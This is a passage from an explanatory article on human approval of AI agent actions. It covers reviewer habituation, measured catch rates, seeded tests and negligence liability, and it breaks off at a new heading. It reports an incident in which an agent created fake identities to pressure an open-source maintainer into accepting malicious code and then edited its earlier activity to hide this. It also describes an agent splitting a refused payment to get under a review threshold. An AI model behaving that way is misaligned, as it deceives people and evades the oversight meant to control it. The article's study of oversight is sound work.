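# Human sign-off on AI agent actions, reasonable care and who takes the blame

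## What an approval checkpoint does and why it is disputed

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out in other systems. It may edit files, change database records, send messages or pay bills. Many organisations let their agents do routine work unattended but require a person to approve dangerous steps. An approval checkpoint is the point where the agent must wait for that approval. The person who approves or refuses the step is the reviewer, and the organisation that uses the agent and sets up the checkpoint is the deployer.

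The older and looser name for the practice is "human in the loop", which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace to several fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm that the automation might cause. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human's role was to authorise the consequential act. A reviewer of agent actions does both jobs with the same click, but can authorise a payment, committing the organisation to it, without noticing that something is wrong with it. People who argue about approval checkpoints often have only one of these jobs in mind.

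Of the 21 agent products reviewed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), 15 stopped to ask a person's permission during a task as of April 2026. Some agents have further safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines certain high-risk tasks.

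### One payment, from proposal to execution

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay suppliers on behalf of its clients. Each working day the agent proposes 2,000 steps, such as matching invoices, changing supplier records and making transfers, and four of them would do serious harm if they went ahead. Because harmful steps are so rare, a reviewer who approved all 2,000 without reading any would make the right decision 99.8% of the time, but would let through every harmful step. Over a year of 250 working days, that would be 1,000 harmful steps.

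The deployer chooses how many of the 2,000 reach a person. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm regulator, describes four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action, only significant ones such as any payment, only critical ones such as a payment above a set amount, or none, in which case people may audit the agent's work afterwards.

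One of the four harmful steps begins with an email that appears to come from a long-standing supplier and asks the company to use a new bank account. The agent reads it, updates the supplier's record and proposes a transfer of £48,000 to the new account. No money has moved yet. The agent has produced a request that specifies a payment tool, an amount and an account number. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, separates the agent's ability to initiate an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it. The separation holds only if the payment system refuses transfers that lack an approval. If the deployer only instructs the agent to ask first, the agent can still pay without asking.

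Software then determines whether this request needs a person's approval. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends fixed rules that combine the type of operation with signals such as the time of day or recent anomalies. It advises against relying on a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent, because the email that misled the agent could also lead that model to rate the transfer as low-risk.

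If the rules require human approval, the workflow pauses. In one AWS pattern, the system issues a token and stops, and it continues only when an approval application returns the token with a success or failure signal. Before notifying the reviewer, the system should save what the reviewer will need: the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences.

The reviewer can now approve or refuse, and many products also offer a standing approval that covers future actions. Wang and colleagues found that the most common design in production lets the user choose something like "always allow", and each such choice expands what the agent may do without asking. A standing approval for "payments to this supplier" would have covered the transfer to the fraudster. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work but tells deployers to tie each one to a specific command,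 parameter or resource and to keep it revocable.

A transfer goes ahead if the reviewer approves it and stops if the reviewer refuses. If nobody answers in time, the system usually blocks the step and may also pass the request to a second reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. An agent refused a £48,000 transfer might propose two of £24,000, and if only payments above £25,000 go to a person, both would go through without review.

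The log comes last, and AWS wants it to hold the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. If the entry for the £48,000 transfer showed a named employee approving it four seconds after the request arrived, it would be good evidence that the employee authorised the payment but poor evidence that they examined it. Four seconds suggests a rubber stamp, meaning an approval without a real examination of the step. Both sides could use the entry, the company to prove that it had a checkpoint and the client to prove that the checkpoint did nothing.

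### An action, a plan or a finished product

The £48,000 request was for approval of a single action, which is what users approve in most of the products surveyed by Wang and colleagues. A deployer can instead ask for approval of a plan before the agent starts, or of the finished work before anyone uses it. With Devin, a coding agent, the user approves the plan at the start and reviews the code at the end.

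The choice changes what the reviewer can notice. Someone who approves the plan "pay all invoices due on Friday" sees the whole task but not the altered account number. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions, though an agent may not follow its plan. Someone who reviews only the finished product also misses things. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, distinguishes the code an agent produces from the actions it takes along the way, because the effects of those actions may never appear in the code. In the payments case, an end-of-day report could be accurate even though the agent had sent client records to an outside service while compiling it. Review at the end also comes too late to stop an irreversible transfer.

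Approving actions one at a time avoids both problems but produces a great many requests. Users also seem to treat these requests differently from requests to approve a plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of requests for single actions and rejected 39% of plans. Part of that gap may have little to do with attention, since a user can reject a plan they dislike without thinking it dangerous.

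### Automation bias, complacency and habituation

Three habits of mind turn approvals into rubber stamps, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a government announcement, defines it as over-trusting a system that has performed reliably in the past, which comes closer to describing how the bias grows.

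Complacency is a drop in monitoring. A person who has seen a system work well for a long time stops checking it, and so misses the evidence that something is wrong.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. A reviewer pays less attention to the hundredth prompt than to the first, even if they don't trust the machine.

Drivers using a satnav can show automation bias, complacency or habituation. A driver who reads a "road closed" sign but follows the satnav past it shows automation bias. One who no longer reads the signs, because the satnav has not failed for a year, is complacent. One who no longer hears the speed-limit chime has become habituated. The difference matters when fixing a checkpoint, because an extra on-screen warning might make a complacent reviewer pay attention but will probably do little for a habituated one, who has stopped reading warnings.

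Code reviewers show some signs of habituation to AI agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review as reviewers gained experience. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply grown more lenient. But the agents may have improved, since all four main agents in the study received updates during 2025 and the study had no direct measure of code quality. The reviewers were also judging finished products, so applying the result to a queue of payment requests is a guess. It is a reasonable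 one, because the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described the same drift with permission prompts. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

### Negligence in outline

When an approved step causes harm, the person affected will often turn to the law of negligence. Courts in the United States and other common-law countries use much the same elements as English law, which requires a claimant to establish four things.

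- **Duty.** The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care. English courts are cautious where the loss is purely financial, and generally look for a responsibility that the defendant took on towards the claimant. A company that handles its clients' payments will often have done so, and its contract may give the client a separate claim.
- **Breach.** The defendant must have fallen short of reasonable care, which is the care that a reasonable person or organisation would have taken in the same position. In the payments case the shortfall could lie with the reviewer who clicked without reading, or with the deployer who sent one person more requests than anyone could read.
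- **Causation.** The breach must have made a difference. If an attentive reviewer with the same screen would also have approved the £48,000 transfer, then the inattentive click did not cause the loss. The client would do better to complain about the screen.
- **Harm.** The claimant must have suffered a loss of a foreseeable kind. A rubber stamp on a harmless payment injures nobody and gives nobody a claim, so a deployer can run a poor checkpoint for years before any court hears of it.

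An employer can be liable for its own carelessness, for instance in how it designed the checkpoint. It is also liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The employee remains liable too, in principle, but claimants usually pursue the employer, which has the money and the insurance.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how these rules apply to unintended harm caused by AI. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement does not bind the courts, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets and smart contracts. In the taskforce's view, an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable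 for the agent. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons concluded from the draft that an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the agent wrongfully, even if the employer is not at fault.

A client who relies on vicarious liability must prove that the reviewer was careless, so the judgment finds fault with the reviewer even though the company pays. Human approval may also affect the liability of the firm that built the agent. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. This suggests that a developer whose product requires human approval has moved some of its own risk onto the reviewers.

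### What the dispute is about

One argument for the checkpoint is that a competent person's approval is still the usual sign that an organisation took care. Companies required a second signature on large payments long before they had agents. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents that includes technical limits on what they may initiate. It still requires an identifiable person behind high-risk decisions such as fund transfers, on the ground that responsibility for them cannot pass to a machine. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, said that its staff must sign off on the transactions its agents initiate, under criteria that include legal review, regulation and ethics. The company is loosening this arrangement as it comes to trust the agents more.

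Wang and colleagues also argue that whether an action is right often depends on what the user intended, which the agent's instructions may not make clear. A person at the company can phone the supplier to ask about the new account, but a second AI model checking the first has only the same email, which may deceive it too. Wang and colleagues further argue from common practice, since none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That argument soon became weaker, because in August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for several of its plans, in place of most requests for permission. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

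Critics reply that the signature protects the company and exposes the reviewer to blame. Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, told TechTarget that companies say "human in the loop" the way they say "sign this form", and nobody reads the form. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on agents in smaller companies, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed systems. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The payments company's log records the employee who approved the £48,000 transfer, but not the manager who decided that one person could review the whole queue.

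The critics describe the incentives well, but their argument is weaker as a statement of law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shares their view but acknowledges that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews it. Vicarious liability also weakens the strongest version of their argument, because a company cannot avoid liability for a client's loss by showing that its own employee was careless. The reviewer may face a greater risk of losing their job or reputation than of paying damages.

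A third group thinks the answer depends on how the deployer runs the checkpoint. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising agents wears away the attention and skill that supervision needs. They would keep human oversight but add regular breaks and rotation, planted errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, and a rule that nobody may give an approval they benefit from. AWS objects to sending every action to a person, which it says produces rubber stamps, and equally to sending none. Leiva wants reviewers to have the authority to stop a step without any penalty. All of these positions depend on the empirical assumption that a better-run checkpoint would catch the four harmful payments. Mitchell and colleagues draw their remedies mostly from research on earlier kinds of automation, and they label a few as new proposals.

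Others would place accountability higher up, however well the checkpoint works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats human oversight as a control that the organisation operates, and holds that the organisation remains responsible throughout. For example, it counts the approvals of a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day as evidence that the design failed. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and would make the people who configure the agent entirely responsible through strict liability, which means liability without proof of fault. The payments company would then owe its client the £48,000 whether or not the reviewer had read the request. It would still have a reason to run a good checkpoint, since it would have fewer such sums to repay, but it could no longer use the reviewer's signature as a defence.

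## Measuring how many dangerous steps reviewers catch

The catch rate is the share of harmful steps that a reviewer refuses. Companies can rarely calculate it from ordinary records, because logs show refusals but don't distinguish harmful approvals from harmless ones. A company may learn of the harmful approvals weeks later or never. A payments reviewer who stops all four harmful transfers in a day leaves nearly the same log as one who stops none, because both approve almost everything. In 2026 Anthropic avoided this problem by planting the harmful steps itself.

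### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt's text changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

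Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic put the same commands through machine screening, an automated check that allows, blocks or escalates a step before any person sees it. The screening blocked 937 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that it allowed.

| | Machine blocked | Machine allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
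| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column is the relevant one for a deployer who plans to have a person review the commands the machine lets through. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the machine had missed, about 5%. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the machine's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the commands the machine missed probably looked harmless to people too.

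Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the machine's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this kind of decline to approval fatigue, which is much the same as habituation.

A payments reviewer who did no better than the testers would stop, on average, one harmful payment about every two days (4 × 0.136 = 0.54 a day). On more than half of days they would stop none. Over a year, about 860 of the 1,000 harmful payments would go through.

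Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using data only from customers who had agreed to this. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with machine screening. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not a fair sample of all sessions.

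### Objections to the test

Anthropic sells the product and published the results to justify changing the product's default setting. Its announcement does not list the dangerous commands or explain how it chose them. If most were commands that the screening was built to recognise, the results would overstate how well it works. The announcement also omits the share of harmless commands that the screening blocked in the experiment. A check that stops 89% of dangerous commands is much less useful if it also stops a tenth of the safe ones.

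These objections mostly concern the machine's figure. A deployer can distrust the 89% and still believe that 910 people clicked "approve".

The human figure has other weaknesses, and the most serious is the setting. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a command that would wipe a folder of practice files, and may even have been right to approve it. They were also paid to get through a session. But they knew that someone was watching, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a fraudulent payment looks like an honest one. It is hard to tell whether, on balance, the setting made them catch more or fewer dangerous steps than reviewers would in real work.

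Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could also mean either that one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. A deployer would respond to the first by choosing reviewers more carefully and to the second by changing the job, but the experiment can't show which is true. The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because it compares different people. Testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, unless the vendor randomized the timing, which the announcement does not mention.

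On his blog the day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted the result about people. He had long thought that asking users to click "OK" every few steps would not produce safe behaviour. He had doubts about the machine, which still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to the data and tools that could cause harm.

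No independent repeat of the experiment seems to have appeared by November 2026. The closest is a smaller study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In one part, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day and allowed or denied each of its 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

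Several differences could explain the gap. Unwanted actions made up 39% of the actions in Yan's study, while Anthropic's had one unwanted prompt in a whole session. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions each, so they had little time to tire. Their prompts also described each action in ordinary words, with the amount or the recipient, whereas a coding agent shows a command. (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an experiment with 80 participants, varies the information on the approval screen.) The actions also differed in how bad they looked. Thirty of Yan's 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport, unasked, to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

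In another part of Yan's study, a model screened the actions first and sent ten of the 18 to a person, including all seven unwanted ones. The 44 people in that group still approved 46% of the unwanted actions. Yan also cites a stress test, using deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority.

In a 2026 case, a person caught a much harder deception. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI models on cyber-security challenges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to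 press one maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

That maintainer had advantages a payments reviewer lacks. The code came from strangers and would have gone into the maintainer's own project, and pressure from unknown accounts may have raised suspicion. AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. One refusal shows that a careful person can catch a planned deception, but not how often this happens.

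### Why people miss rare errors

Dangerous requests are hard to catch partly because they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and they have mostly studied it in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that produced the standard result. Observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

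Professional searchers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that real targets occur in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. The payments queue's rate of 0.2% is in the same range.

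Part of the explanation is a shift in the searcher's criterion, meaning the amount of evidence they want before they report a target. The shift is natural for a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, that reviewer should refuse a request only when the evidence on the screen is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely to appear with a harmful request as with a harmless one. That ratio is 1 when half of all requests are harmful and 499 when four in 2,000 are.

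Suppose one payment in 500 is fraudulent, and a recently changed bank account is 50 times as common among fraudulent payments as among honest ones. The chance that a payment with a changed account is fraudulent is still only 50/(50 + 499), or about 9%. A reviewer who approves every such payment will be right about ten times in eleven.

The answer changes when the two mistakes have different costs. If missing a fraud costs 1,000 times as much as holding up an honest payment while someone phones the supplier, the required ratio falls from 499 to about 0.5, and the reviewer should hold every payment to a changed account. So a deployer that judges reviewers by their overall accuracy, or by how quickly they clear the queue, pushes them towards the wrong criterion, and reviewers who approve too much may be doing what their targets reward.

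Other explanations exist, and they can operate together. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a motor habit, in which people who almost always give the same answer start giving it before they have finished looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

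The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing searchers to respond more slowly. The only change that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. A deployer considering a second reviewer or a five-second delay on the "approve" button should therefore test whether it works, although searching an image and checking a payment are different tasks.

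Rarity cannot be the whole reason for Anthropic's result. Even the early catch rate of 17% is far below the 70% that Wolfe's observers managed when 1% of images contained a target. Those observers only had to look for the target, while a permission prompt interrupts a developer who is trying to write software. A full-time payments reviewer's situation is probably somewhere between the two.

### What an approval rate can tell a deployer

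Anthropic may well be right that many Claude Code users click by reflex, but the 97% approval rate it cites for single actions is not enough to prove it. A high rate can also mean that few requests deserve refusal. A perfect payments reviewer, for example, would approve 99.8% of requests, since only four in 2,000 deserve refusal.

A reviewer with an approval rate of 97% could be catching almost any share of the harmful requests. In the payments queue, that rate would mean 60 refusals a day. Those could include all four harmful payments, or the reviewer could be refusing requests at random and stopping a harmful one about every eight working days. Changes in the rate over time are just as hard to interpret. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. If the rate has risen since then, users may have stopped reading the requests, the agent may be proposing fewer bad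 commands, or a different mix of people may be using it.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is no better a guide, since it does not show that users read the other 61% carefully.

Approval rates also leave out requests that nobody saw. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31 of the 105, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files, so the user had little to judge.

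Reviewers can also pay attention outside the approval prompts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. A user who allows every action but stops the agent when something looks odd would have a refusal rate of zero.

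### Seeded tests

The reliable way to measure a catch rate is to run seeded tests, as Anthropic did. These are harmless copies of dangerous requests, placed in the queue to see whether the reviewer refuses them. Because the deployer knows how many it planted, it can count how many the reviewer missed.

Airport security tests screeners with a well-known method called threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a weapon to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns that it was a test, and the system records the result. The payments company could do the same with its altered bank account. It would copy a real fraud, change the names and amounts, and mark the copy so that the payment system will never execute it, even if the reviewer approves it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests replaying near misses as well as inventing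 failures. With a replayed near miss, the deployer knows that the request once fooled somebody.

Suppose the company plants three such requests each working day. After 20 days it has planted 60, and reviewers have refused 45. The measured catch rate is 45/60, or 75%. But 60 is a small number, and a different 60 might have given a different answer. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the exercise. The Wilson formula works well for numbers this small:

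(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured catch rate (0.75), n is the number of tests (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 0.735 ± 0.107, or about 63% to 84%. In the payments queue, that means reviewers stop 2.5 to 3.4 of the four harmful payments on an average day, and roughly 160 to 370 get through in a year.

More tests narrow the interval slowly. Four times as many, with 180 refusals out of 240, would give about 69% to 80%. If the 60 tests were shared among six reviewers and one of them refused seven out of ten, that person's interval would run from about 40% to 89%, which is far too wide to justify ranking or disciplining staff. The interval around the 13.6% in Anthropic's study is about 12% to 16%, so chance is a minor problem there, and the doubts about the figure concern the study's setting. The formula also assumes that the tests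 are independent. Sixty tests on one bad Friday would produce a misleadingly narrow interval, so the deployer should spread them at random over days, reviewers and times, including late in a shift.

The number of planted requests can also affect how many reviewers catch. Planting three a day raises the share of dangerous-looking requests from 0.2% to 0.35%, so the queue still feels normal. Planting sixty in one day would raise it to about 3%, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would then catch a larger share than they do on an ordinary day. The test would probably overstate their usual catch rate.

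A reviewer who refused everything would pass every seeded test, so the deployer also needs the refusal rate, the share of all requests that the reviewer refuses. Reviewers who refuse 75% of planted frauds and 1% of all requests are telling frauds from legitimate requests. Anthropic's figures look much worse. Its testers refused 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, and ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. The testers and users are different groups, but by that point the testers may have been doing little better than refusing at random.

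Review times are useful mainly for spotting approvals that were too quick to be careful, like the four-second approval of the £48,000 transfer. A long review time is much weaker evidence of care. In a study of 400 code reviewers, Yu and colleagues found that the median time from a proposed change to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while approvals rose and comments fell. The extra time was probably spent waiting in a queue. A deployer should record how long the request was open on the reviewer's screen, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists as dwell time, separately from how long it waited. Even dwell time includes time the reviewer spent looking at something else.

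The text of reviewers' comments is a poor substitute. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) scored comments from the same code reviews on four measures, such as how specific they were and whether they asked for a change. None declined as approvals rose. A classifier that compared the overall style of each reviewer's comments did detect a drift, but it scored only slightly better than a rule that labelled every comment as late (0.74 against 0.71 on a standard measure).

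Asking the reviewers doesn't help much either. In Yan's study, people reported a high sense of control under every arrangement, including the one that blocked the least. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, which found that their oversight often lapsed without their noticing. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking instead whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The payments company could measure how often reviewers open the supplier's record before approving a transfer to a new account. This data is easy to collect, but a reviewer could learn to open the record without reading it.

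Reviewers learn to recognise seeded tests, especially if the fake suppliers have odd names or the tests always arrive at the same hour. The tests also cover only the kinds of fraud that the company already knows about. The company can't tell from a 75% catch rate on altered bank accounts whether its reviewers would catch an agent that splits one payment into two to avoid the checkpoint.

It is also unclear whether seeded tests make reviewers better. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* considers inserted targets as a remedy for that effect, which it describes as stubborn. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better at finding cancers than having two people read each scan. A deployer can justify seeded tests as a measurement and treat any gain in alertness as a bonus.

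A planted test measures the reviewer's catch rate if the deployer places it directly in front of the reviewer, and the catch rate of the whole review chain if the deployer places it in the agent's output before any machine screening. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes the second method for AI developers, who would count the share of deliberately planted flaws that pass every stage of review. People at such companies see only a small fraction of what agents do. According to the report, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50.

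The two rates cannot simply be combined. If a company's machine stops 89% of harmful payments and its reviewers stop 75%, multiplying the two miss rates suggests that 97% are stopped. That figure is correct only if reviewers are as good at spotting the harmful payments that the machine misses as they are at spotting the rest. Anthropic's testers caught 15% of the commands that the machine blocked and 5% of those it allowed.

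## When a signature counts as reasonable care

Suppose the £48,000 transfer goes through and the client sues. The payments company's best defence is that it followed industry custom by having a person approve large payments, that it put a competent employee at the last point where anyone could stop the money, and that the employee's independent choice caused the loss. Courts give some weight to each claim, though less than a deployer might hope.

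### Industry custom

The best-known American case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by Judge Learned Hand (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale sank the last barge in each tow. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts that would have sent a careful captain into shelter, but neither tug had a working radio receiver, and most tug owners did not supply one. Hand still held the tugs liable. He accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device and that the courts must decide what care requires.

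Hand's remark about whole industries went further than the case needed, because the tug business had no settled custom. One company supplied receivers and the rest left it to their crews. American courts have kept citing him, though. The list in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* includes federal appeals courts in 2020 and 2022 and a Wisconsin federal court in 2023. An English court could find his reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

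A deployer could show that it followed custom by citing a survey like that of Wang and colleagues, in which 15 of 21 agent products stopped to ask permission. This is decent evidence that asking is normal, but the client's complaint would be about how the company handled the request, which the survey did not cover. Custom may also be changing. A client could point out that Claude Code now screens actions automatically, and quote Hand's view that when some owners think a device necessary, the others are "too slack".

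The tugs carried radios, but the sets belonged to the captains, and the owner neither supplied nor checked them. A deployer that tells its reviewers to be careful but gives them no time or supplier records to work with is in much the same position as that owner.

A less famous part of the judgment is closer to rubber-stamping. The barge owners argued that their contracts excused them because they had taken reasonable means to make the barges seaworthy. Someone had examined the pumps, but Hand called the examinations "perfunctory" and found that proper ones would have prevented the loss, so the excuse failed. The parallel is not exact, because Hand expected the owners to support their excuse with evidence, whereas a client who sues for negligence has to prove the carelessness.

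### Safeguards that the deployer knows are weak

Using a competent reviewer is evidence of care if the company had reason to expect the reviewer to catch problems. Suppose the company ran seeded tests and found that its reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If it then left the checkpoint unchanged, a court could treat the results as evidence of breach, since the company knew that most harmful payments would get through.

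Hand later proposed a formula for judging precautions, and Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies it to the human in the loop. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution would prevent only some of the harm, the fair comparison is between its cost and the losses it would prevent. Suppose £500,000 a year spent on more reviewers would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to 75%. Of the 1,000 harmful payments proposed each year, 250 would get through instead of 864, so the money would stop 614 of them. At an average loss of £5,000 each, that is about £3.1 million, and the company was negligent not to spend it. The spending would be worthwhile at any average loss above about £814.

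Judges seldom do this calculation explicitly, and Htin notes that some scholars prefer accounts of negligence that don't rest on costs. He also sees a difficulty with B. A hospital may use an AI tool because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, so the burden on a doctor asked to verify its findings approaches infinity. Some people would conclude that nobody was negligent. A payments company would struggle to make that argument, because a changed account number is easy to understand and can be checked with a phone call.

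### The reviewer's choice as the cause

If the reviewer is an employee, the company gains little by blaming them, because it is vicariously liable for their carelessness.

The argument helps the company more when the reviewer works for somebody else. If an outside firm reviews the payments, the company is usually not vicariously liable for that firm's mistakes, and the client may have to show that the company chose or supervised the firm badly. If the client's own staff approve the payments, the company can say that the client was partly at fault. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, writes mainly about companies that create AI products. She argues that these companies have long defended injury claims by pointing to human error, and that a human in the loop gives them more chances to do so. Some now use contract terms to make consumers supervise systems they cannot understand. In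 these arrangements the human can act as a liability shield, mainly protecting the organisation from legal responsibility.

Even when the reviewer is an outsider, the company must show that the approval broke the chain of causation between its own carelessness and the loss. In Colorado, according to the trial lawyer Rick Wagner in Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026), a later act by someone else breaks the chain only if it was unforeseeable and fully independent of what the defendant did. Even a crime by a third party does not automatically break it, and the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen.

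The £48,000 loss involved two such acts, the fraudster's email and the reviewer's click. Fraudsters often send false changes of bank details. The company set up the checkpoint because it expected some bad requests, and it could also expect a busy reviewer to miss some of them. The company would have a better argument if the reviewer had taken a bribe or used a colleague's login to release a payment that the system had blocked.

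The EU has addressed a similar argument in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that contributes to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The developer of a defective agent therefore could not reduce its liability to an injured person by blaming a careless reviewer at the deployer, although it could ask the deployer to share the cost afterwards. Its liability may be reduced if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was at fault, which could include a careless reviewer. Htin adds that courts must presume a causal link when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The claimant must still show that the link is likely. The directive would not help the client recover the £48,000,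 because it compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damaged property and lost data.

### Too little time to review

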